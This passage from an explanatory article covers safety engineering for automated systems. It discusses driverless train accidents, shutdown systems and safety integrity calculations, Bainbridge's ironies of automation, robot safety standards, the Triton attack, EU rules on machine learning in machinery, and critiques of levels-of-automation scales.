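The braking calculation does not include people who fall off a platform. A driver might see the person, but at 80 km/h would need nearly 300 metres to stop, which is often farther than anyone can see in a curved tunnel. Keeping people off the track protects them better than a driver or a camera does.

Most driverless metros run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, which keep people and objects off the track. The largest remaining gap is the platform edge, which can be closed with platform doors. According to older UITP figures in the International Railway Journal, 85% of stations on automated lines had them. Some lines instead use intrusion detection, such as sensors beside the platform that stop approaching trains when something falls onto the track. The train itself still can't do much more than run, stop and open its doors, while control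 room staff watch the cameras, answer passengers over the intercom and send people to a stranded train.

Closing off the track is expensive. Washington's transit authority hopes to run its Red Line without anyone in the cab as early as 2033. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) puts the cost at nearly $1 billion, including platform barriers.

For most faults, the safe response is to stop the train and hold back the trains behind it. Fire in a tunnel is the main exception. Smoke collects around a stopped train, passengers may have to walk along a dark track, and firefighters may take a long time to reach them. In October 1995, a burning metro train stopped in a tunnel in Baku, Azerbaijan, and nearly 300 people died. Operators usually run a burning train to the next station if it can still move, and on many lines, pulling the emergency handle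 between stations doesn't stop the train until it gets there. Designers have to build this exception into an automated system in advance, because otherwise the system may stop a burning train in a tunnel.

Passengers may also have to leave a train that can't reach a station. John Samuelsen, head of the US Transport Workers Union, told McMurray that passengers would be left to evacuate themselves, "a disaster in a system which runs on a third rail". Samuelsen's union has an interest in keeping drivers, but operators of driverless trains do have to plan for evacuations, and cutting the power remotely solves only part of the problem. Having staff on board doesn't guarantee a quick evacuation either. The Japan Times (2016) reported that, after a passenger set himself on fire on a Japanese bullet train in 2015, investigators found that the operator had been slow to get people out. Passengers who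 stopped to look had blocked the way for others.

### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. The moving train was driving itself, but the fault was in the protection system.

Each block had a track circuit, which sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles short-circuit the signal before it reaches the receiver, and the block registers as occupied. A power cut or a broken wire has the same effect, so most faults stop trains unnecessarily rather than leave a train undetected. At Fort Totten the circuit's electronics had begun to oscillate, producing a false signal that so closely resembled the real one that the block registered as empty while a train was standing in it.

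The system could not detect the first train in its block, and it sent speed commands only to blocks that registered as occupied. The train, which its operator was driving by hand, therefore received none. A fail-safe rule cut its permitted speed to zero, and it stopped in that block. Behind it, the second train's permitted speed also dropped to zero, but 39 seconds later it returned to 55 mph and the train accelerated. The trains collided less than a minute later, and investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in.

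This was a common-cause failure. The protection system, the driving system and the control centre's display all relied on the track circuit, so the controllers had no independent way to see the stopped train.

The same kind of fault had caused two near-collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005, and stored data showed that the circuit there had been malfunctioning since at least 1988, when the data began. The track circuits needed a kind of maintenance that their manufacturer had never specified. The Metro worked out part of it after the Rosslyn incidents by devising a better test for the fault, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 crash was familiar with that test. It would have exposed the Fort Totten fault if crews had used it after recent work on the circuit.

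After the crash, the Metro put every train under manual control. This did not repair the track circuits, and the protection system governed manual trains as well. Manual control may still have been sensible while nobody knew how many other circuits were faulty, since someone already driving might react a little sooner to a train ahead.

Automatic driving returned to Washington's Metro only after 15 years. WMSC (2025), a report by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, records approval for the Red Line from 9 December 2024 and for the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May 2025. The other three lines followed on 15 June, according to WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver* (2025). Operators stay in the cab, watch the track and close the doors. Written rules require them to drive by hand in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track,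 and when people are working on the line.

After the return to automatic driving, Red Line trains overran their stopping points about 220 times between December 2024 and April 2025, compared with 144 times on the whole network in all of 2023, The GW Hatchet (2025) reported. A safety watchdog advised against extending automatic driving to other lines. Randy Clarke, the Metro's chief executive, replied that it was "not a safety issue". WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Red Line had 30 overruns in April, a reliability of 99.99%, and that automatic trains had passed no red signals since December. At that rate, 30 overruns would mean about 300,000 station stops in the month, which is plausible. Clarke had a point, because the driving system is responsible for stopping accurately at platforms, and the protection system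 was still keeping trains apart. But an overrun can injure someone if the doors open beyond the platform.

### The wrong way out of Shin-Sugita, 2019

Yokohama's Seaside Line had run without staff on its trains since 1994. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a train due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus set off in the wrong direction, travelled about 24 metres and hit the buffers at about 25 km/h. Seventeen of the 25 passengers were hurt.

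*Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) traces the accident to one wire. Two wires carried the direction signal to the motors. Voltage on one meant outbound, voltage on the other meant inbound, and voltage on both stopped the train. With no voltage on either, the motor controller kept the last direction it had used.

The outbound wire had been rubbing against a steel beam and broke during an earlier outbound trip. That trip continued normally because the controller had stored the direction. The inbound trip was also normal because the other wire was intact. When the train next had to leave Shin-Sugita, neither wire carried a voltage, so the motors turned in the inbound direction, towards the buffers. If the designers had made "no voltage" mean "stop", the broken wire would have halted the train on the earlier trip and caused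 only a delay.

Two other checks could have caught the error. Before departure, the train reported its direction to equipment at the station, which confirmed that it was correct. But the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) found that the report came from the circuit that selected which end of the train was the front, not from the wires to the motors, so the check did not show whether the instruction had reached the motors. The train also had no working way to detect that it was moving backwards.

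According to Myanmar Digital News, the three people monitoring the line noticed nothing until the collision triggered an emergency stop. They had very little time, as a train that accelerates steadily to 25 km/h over 24 metres takes about seven seconds.

The direction memory came from trains with drivers, who used it to back up slightly after overshooting a platform. On those trains, a driver would also notice the train going the wrong way and brake. The Yokohama designers kept the memory, although their trains had no driver to catch the error. The board also found it unclear which company had been responsible for making the parts work together.

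Both trains were doing routine work on closed track, with no intruder or unusual conditions on the line, when equipment falsely indicated that a block was empty in one case and that the train's direction was correct in the other. A narrow task and a closed environment reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but they didn't prevent these accidents. Both railways needed an independent measurement of what the train was doing.

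### Ore trains on public roads

Driverless trains do not always need closed track. In the Pilbara, in Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto hauls iron ore in trains about 2.4 km long with nobody on board, on lines that cross public roads. Hughes (2022), in a presentation for the company, counts 47 publicly accessible crossings on the driverless part of the network, while Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* gives 42.

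Rio Tinto introduced the system in stages. Trains first drove themselves with drivers on board, ready to intervene. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* reports that trains had covered more than 65% of the network's kilometres this way by the time the regulator approved driverless running in 2018. By 2022 they had run more than 30 million km fully autonomously.

According to Hughes, removing the driver changed little at the crossings because drivers who try to avoid a vehicle rarely succeed. A loaded train weighs about 37,000 tonnes and takes more than 700 metres to stop. If a train needs exactly 700 metres to stop from 80 km/h and a car stalls on a crossing 300 metres ahead, the train will still be doing about 60 km/h when it reaches the car, even if the driver brakes at once. Crossings were already dangerous before automation. Hughes cites 244 collisions and 5,843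 near misses across Australia in five years.

The one useful thing a driver did at a crossing was notice that the train had hit something. A train that heavy might stay on the rails after a collision, and Hughes asks how the company would learn of one in such a remote place. Rio Tinto has since put cameras at every public crossing and on the locomotives, and staff can monitor them from Perth, some 1,500 km away.

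The Pilbara trains show that a driverless railway doesn't need a completely closed track. Road users are supposed to give way, the crossings have active warnings, and there is little traffic, so the train never has to predict what a motorist will do and keeps going, as it would with a driver. The engineers again kept the train's task narrow, this time by relying on other people to keep clear. Relying on others is easier to defend for ore trains in a near-empty region than for a machine in a crowd, especially since the trains couldn't stop in time anyway. A vehicle that could stop in time, such as a car on a city street, would have to recognise when it should.

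## Automatic protection in industrial plants and around robots since the 1970s

Chemical plants and refineries usually have the independent measurement that the railways in Washington and Yokohama lacked, because engineers separate the equipment that runs a process from the equipment that shuts it down. They can do this because a simple device can quickly put most plants into a safe state, for example by closing a valve.

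### One loop to fill the tank and another to stop it

Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use a storage tank as an example. A control system measures the liquid level and adjusts a valve to set the filling rate. If a fault opens the valve at the wrong moment, the tank may overflow.

A safety function is a separate automatic action that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. On the tank, the sensor is a second level gauge, which sends its reading to a logic unit. The logic unit compares the reading with a fixed limit, perhaps 95% full. When the level reaches that limit, the logic unit cuts the power to a shutdown valve in the filling pipe, and a spring closes the valve. A power cut or a broken wire also closes the valve, so these faults stop the filling unnecessarily but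 don't cause an overflow.

The safety function's task is much simpler than the controller's. It makes one comparison, regardless of why the level rose, and engineers can test it by raising the level signal and watching the valve.

The second gauge matters because a stuck gauge can cause the overflow that the safety function is meant to prevent. If both loops relied on one gauge and it stuck at 60%, the controller would keep filling the tank and the shutdown valve would stay open. A second sensor isn't always enough. In December 2005, the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck at the Buncefield depot, north of London. The tank had an independent high-level switch, but the official investigation found that it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

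A controller runs continuously, so its faults tend to show up quickly. But a safety function may wait years for a "demand", the engineers' word for an event that requires it to act. According to NTNU's teaching notes on testing these systems, a fault can stay hidden until the next demand or test, so plants test their safety functions at regular intervals.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers originally built shutdown systems from relays and compressed-air devices. As programmable electronics replaced these parts, companies needed an agreed way to decide how far to trust the new equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing its general standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. IEC 61511, for process plants such as refineries and chemical works, followed in 2003.

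IEC 61508 deals with mistakes and breakdowns differently. To catch errors in specification, design and software, it prescribes a procedure that runs from the first hazard analysis through operation to decommissioning. For equipment that breaks down at random, it sets numerical targets. A safety function that acts only occasionally gets one of four safety integrity levels, according to its average probability of failing when needed:

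| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The company works backwards from the risk it will accept. Suppose the tank's control system would cause an overflow once in ten years, and the company will tolerate one in 1,000 years. The safety function must then fail on demand no more than 1% of the time, which is the lower edge of level 2.

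Whether a particular design meets that target depends on how often it breaks down unnoticed and how often somebody tests it. Suppose the whole loop (gauge, logic unit and valve) suffers 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous, undetected failures an hour, and the plant tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Just after a test the loop is almost certainly working. Just before the next one, the probability that it has failed is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760, or 1.75%. The average over the year is half that:

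2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³

This just reaches level 2, and it would limit overflows to about one in 1,140 years. Testing every six months would halve the probability.

A second complete loop, either of which can stop the filling, appears to do far better. If the two fail independently, the formula is

(2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760)² ÷ 3 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

Suppose that 5% of the failures have a common cause and disable both loops, perhaps because the same technician set both gauges wrongly. The independent 95% contribute about 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. The shared 5% behave like a single loop with a twentieth of the failure rate, which adds 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. The design is still at level 3, but it is five times as likely to fail as first calculated. A third loop would reduce the figure only to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ because, as with autopilot channels, adding another doesn't help with shared failures.

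The common-cause share is hard to measure. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, based their estimates on operating experience and wrote checklists for particular types of equipment. A single plant would learn slowly from its own tests. Lundteigen and Rausand calculated that one component with the failure rate used here would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one.

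Repairs can add more to the probability of failure on demand than hidden failures do. In another of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a two-channel system has half the failure rate used above and each repair takes a month. Hidden failures contribute only 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability. Running the plant with both channels disconnected during repairs adds 1.5 × 10⁻³, nearly 60 times as much. Stopping the process for the repair would add nothing, but the plant would lose a month's production.

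The formulas above are simplified. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's fuller versions, which include repair time and the faults that equipment detects itself. exida's *The Key Variables Needed for PFDavg Calculation* warns that even those leave out important variables and can make an unsafe design look acceptable. exida sells safety certification, so it has an interest in more elaborate analysis, but a component failure rate easily leaves out problems like Buncefield's missing padlock.

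### What automation leaves for the operator

Shutting down a plant is expensive and restarting it has its own dangers, so companies want someone to deal with trouble before it reaches the shutdown limit. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes this harder for control-room operators.

She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that may come with little support. Most of these tasks involve watching the automation or taking over when it fails.

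Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. When experienced process operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to step in, so the job then calls for more skill than usual. (Pilots have the same difficulty with their autopilots.)

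Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm hasn't had that time. She also suspected that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

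Operators also find it hard to monitor an automatic system. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than an operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions as they happen.

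Bainbridge recommended alarms for any rare event that somebody must notice quickly. But she asked who would notice when the alarm system itself failed, and warned that a mass of flashing red lights would only confuse people. A refinery fire at Milford Haven in Wales in 1994 confirmed her warning about confusion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Engineering bodies later published guidance on limiting alarms and ranking them by urgency.

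Showing each measurement beside its target makes deviations easier to see, but Bainbridge doubted that this would help much if operators rarely had a reason to look. A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted automation to report unusual corrections and to fail obviously. She proposed permanently wired displays for the most important readings, so that operators could still see them if the computer failed. She also wondered whether a display could be too good, because people may learn little about a plant from information they never have to think about.

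She also proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impossible, train on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies. Written procedures can't cover such faults either, so operators have to use their own judgement. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to safety engineering in general, arguing that training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them, although engineers tend to treat that variability as a defect.

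Bainbridge thought a shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

Bainbridge's argument rests on the attention experiments, a handful of studies of operators and pilots, and a good deal of reasoning. *The ironies of automation*, a review written 30 years later, found the same problems in its case studies, although the technology had become faster and more reliable. But neither Bainbridge's paper nor the review shows that automation makes plants more dangerous overall. If automation cut the number of emergencies to a tenth and doubled the chance that operators mishandled each one, accidents would still fall by 80%. Bainbridge's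 concern is the emergencies that remain. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

### Robots come out of the cage

Factory robots create a different problem, because the person in danger may be standing next to the machine. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker in Michigan, became, by many accounts, the first person killed by a robot. Accounts differ on how it happened. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that he was fetching a part when a robot's arm hit his head. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), probably the better source, records that he had gone into an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him.

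A court entered a $10 million judgment against Litton, which had made the storage system, and the parties later settled without Litton admitting fault. Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had not sent Williams for training and had let him enter while the lockout that should have kept the machinery off was not in use. The appeal court rejected Litton's claim without deciding whether the allegations were true.

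The usual protection was to fence the robot off and fit the gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. This protects people only if the gate is the only way in. *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, by the US government research institute NIOSH, describes a fatal accident at a die-casting company in July 1984. The robot stood behind a safety rail with an interlocked gate, but the rail had gaps of 32 inches at one end and 19 inches at the other. An operator with 15 years' experience got inside, possibly to clean the floor, and the robot pinned him against a steel post installed to restrict the robot's movement. The robot stalled but kept pushing. A colleague found him only after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes, and he died five days later.

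The institute thought the man's own behaviour might have been the main cause. He had finished a safety course three weeks earlier, and colleagues had warned him about going in. But the institute also recommended full fences with interlocked gates, and the company closed the gaps with such a fence. The recommendation to use fences was surely the more useful lesson, since training had already failed.

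A fence protects the people outside it, but somebody has to go in to program and repair the robot. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance. In one example, a worker wiped a dirty sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal needed to continue the program, and the robot started moving again and hit him. For programming inside the fence, OSHA calls for robots to move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, which gives a person some chance of getting clear.

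Robots that share a workspace with people extend this idea to ordinary production. ISO's 2016 technical specification *Robots and robotic devices* sets out four methods. The robot can stop when someone enters its area, or move only while a person guides it by hand. It can also slow down or stop to keep a safe distance, or limit its power and force so that a collision shouldn't injure anyone.

Keeping a safe distance needs a calculation much like the one for trains. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that is approaching at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop. In that half-second the person covers 0.8 metres and the robot about 0.3, so the robot must begin to react when they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error.

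Force limits are appealing because they don't require predicting what the person or the robot will do. But whether a given force is safe depends on what the robot is holding. A gentle push that may be harmless from a padded arm is dangerous when the arm holds a blade. OSHA warns that even robots that can lift only 3 kilograms may be used in very dangerous work.

According to IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", so a company has to assess the whole job, including the tool and the workpiece. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says that the revision took nearly eight years, incorporated a 2016 specification, and made explicit the requirements for safety functions that earlier editions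 had only implied. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test for the maximum force of one class of robots, and requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

Robots could work outside safety cages because engineers limited their speed, force and distance from people instead. People moving around the robots made the job less predictable, but sensors could still measure all three quantities directly.

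### The Triton attack

Cybersecurity had become a safety matter well before the robot standard was revised. In 2017 intruders installed malware, which researchers named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. Someone who controlled them could have stopped the plant at will or, far worse, created a dangerous condition through the ordinary control system and prevented a shutdown.

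That August some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and went to their safe state, which stopped the plant and led investigators to the software. Nobody was hurt. The fail-safe design had worked, although a mistake by the attackers seems to have triggered it. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

The controllers had redundant processors, which protect against random breakdowns but much less against an intruder who can change the program on all of them. The calculation for the tank assumes that failures are accidental, but an attacker can disable every channel at a time of their choosing. The separation between control and protection had also weakened, so the intruders could reach the safety controllers through a computer on the plant's network. A physical key switch on the controllers could block reprogramming,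 but it had been left in the position that allowed changes.

### Machine learning in safety functions

An engineer chose the tank's numerical limit, whereas a camera system that stops a forklift when it recognises a person gets its behaviour from training on examples. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, describes such systems as having "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to a summary by the European Parliament, the manufacturer's own declaration isn't enough for safety components of this kind, or for machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions, and an outside body must assess them.

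The testing company Intertek (2025) reads "self-evolving" more broadly than the term suggests. It includes not only systems that keep learning after sale but also models that have stopped learning, because their unpredictability comes from the training. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from this broad reading, but the reading makes sense, because a model that no longer learns can still fail on an image unlike any it was trained on.

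The tank calculation is poorly suited to such failures. Engineers can estimate how quickly a valve wears out from data on thousands of similar valves. But a vision model that misses a person in an unusual posture will probably miss the same person every time, and a second copy of the model, given the same image, will miss them too. The common-cause share is then close to 100%, and the second channel adds almost no protection. A different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner that reacts to any object, would be a better backup.

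The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) note in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that manufacturers will have no transitional period in which they can choose between the old rules and the new.

The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, but the EU changed that in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, explains that the requirements will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, once the European Commission has written them. This should spare manufacturers a second assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

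The Commission has until August 2028 to set the detailed AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that workers will be in limbo until then. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a worker, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Such a brake would probably still need an outside assessment from January 2027, so the gap is narrower than "limbo" suggests. But the assessors will have to begin work before the detailed requirements exist.

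Official advice on AI in industrial control is even more cautious. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published principles for using AI in the systems that run plants and infrastructure. They advised against letting large language models make safety decisions, and asked operators to keep people in charge and have a safe fallback if the AI fails. They also warned that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need during a failure, much as Bainbridge argued 42 years earlier.

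## Scales of automation levels, from 1978 to AI agents

An operator in charge of a plant might approve every valve movement, or only read a log at the end of the week. Since 1978 researchers have ranked such arrangements on numbered scales, and some now do the same for AI agents. A level may simply describe a machine, so that a buyer and a seller mean the same thing by "automatic". Designers also use scales to decide how much to automate, and regulators can attach duties to a level, such as requiring the driver of a level 2 car to watch the road. A scale that describes machines well may still be a poor guide to designing them or assigning blame.

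### From Fitts's list to ten levels

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at recognising patterns and improvising, for example, and machines were better at reacting fast and repeating routine work. A designer could use the list to give each task to whichever did it better, but this required data on how well people would perform in a system that nobody had built yet. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 1985 review which found that such data did not exist and probably never would.

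Dividing tasks this way also meant that a person and a machine could not share one. At MIT, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were working on remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. With one system in Sheridan's laboratory, an operator could move the arm directly or program it to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, then pulled on it. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any time by pulling a control stick.

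Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked such arrangements on a scale of ten levels. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints the version best known today, which dates from 2000 and runs roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
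| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

In the 1978 version, the computer at level 10 also decided whether to do the job at all, which gave it much more authority.

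The machine does the same work at levels 7 through 9, and only the reporting changes. A refinery's emergency shutdown system is at level 7 because it closes a valve and then sounds an alarm. A household thermostat ranks higher, at level 8, because it shows what it is doing only to someone who checks the display.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, an airliner's collision-avoidance system detects nearby aircraft, works out whether one is getting too close and tells the pilot to climb or descend. On most airliners, the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand. The system is therefore highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, at about level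 4 in choosing an action and at level 1 in carrying it out.

The three researchers offered their model as "an objective basis for deciding" which functions to automate and how far. But Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan as saying in 2018 that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the model was meant only as a starting point for those decisions.

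### Driving levels and the operational design domain

The best-known scale today is for cars, and the engineering society SAE International first issued it in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), ranks a driving feature by how much of the "dynamic driving task" the feature performs for a sustained period. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination.

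| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system can't continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
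| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The operational design domain formally describes the conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, including road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. It is a driving version of the operating envelope. Suppose a manufacturer restricts a feature to dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h. When rain begins, a level 3 feature has to prompt the person to take over. A level 4 feature has to reach a safe state by itself if nobody responds, perhaps by stopping on the hard shoulder. Either way, the car has to detect the rain, so a restriction gives little protection if the sensors can't recognise when it has been breached.

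The level doesn't indicate how large the domain is. A shuttle that follows one campus road on dry days and a taxi that covers a whole city at night can both be level 4, though the taxi's job is far harder.

Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards a car's automation level. SAE International's 2016 edition explains that such systems act only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. This is consistent with a scale that describes who is driving, but it means that a car with excellent emergency braking and a car with none can both be rated level 0. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that a scale with this gap can support design specifications and regulation.

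At SAE's level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive when asked. Bainbridge warned about this kind of sudden takeover in control rooms. The human-factors researcher David Kaber has proposed a different level 3, in which the person is more involved in navigation and monitoring, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

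### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge was right, people should cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues looked for this pattern in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They defined more automation as either a higher level within a stage or automation of a later stage. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

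| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked but made their performance worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method recorded only whether each difference was significant, so the correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much worse people performed.

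The effect was stronger when automation chose the action as well as analysing information. In the six experiments with this kind of automation, the correlation for recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured recovery.

Earlier work, such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The 2014 results did not support a simple rule that intermediate levels are best, since each increase in automation seemed to add to the risk. They did suggest keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they might have to take over.

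Most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four showed no consistent pattern. Routine performance improved with automation in one, worsened in another and stayed the same in two. Only one of the four measured recovery, and it found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a test, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator. The crews worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation had no measurable effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure, and their awareness of the situation improved.

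Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself fails. In the simulator, a valve failed to close while the computerised procedures kept working, and a working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve.

They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The awareness measure, they said, tested operators on which readings were important, not on what the readings currently were. They added that the operators' own ratings did suggest feeling more out of touch as automation increased. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion.

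The objection about the valve seems to rule out treating the simulator study as a refutation. But it doesn't strengthen the 2014 evidence, which still comes mainly from students doing simplified tasks. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied railway signalling, another complex job, and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running. Performance was also most consistent at the highest level of automation. These results support the benefits of automation in realistic work, but they don't show how well professionals recover when it fails.

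### Objections to a single number

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy "attractive" but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. A drone may fly its own route while a person chooses what to photograph, and this division of tasks may change between take-off and landing. The drone is then at several levels at once, so a single number doesn't show which functions someone has delegated or when.

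Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) called the belief that autonomy has only one dimension a "myth". They distinguished a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom to direct itself. A single number can't capture both, and it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be, as the thermostat and refinery examples show.

Some practitioners reached a similar view after trying the scales. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report to the FAA on airlines that had written a strict hierarchy of levels into their cockpit policies. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer in different combinations, and flying by hand with an automatic throttle is not obviously more or less automated than using the autopilot and moving the throttle by hand. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop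 on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that predictions based on levels of automation had been unreliable, but defended the levels as handy and as the best that researchers could offer designers. He hoped that more detailed models would predict better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers had already had 65 years, counting from Fitts, to show that the idea worked. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) also argued for keeping the model, but simplifying some parts and elaborating others.

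Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, treats the level of automation as one design choice among several. *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* adds the choices of which function to automate and when. This approach answers much of the Defense Science Board's complaint, but it no longer describes automation with a single number. Like Bainbridge, Endsley expects more reliable automation to leave people less able to take over, so designers still have to decide how much to automate, even if no scale can determine the answer.

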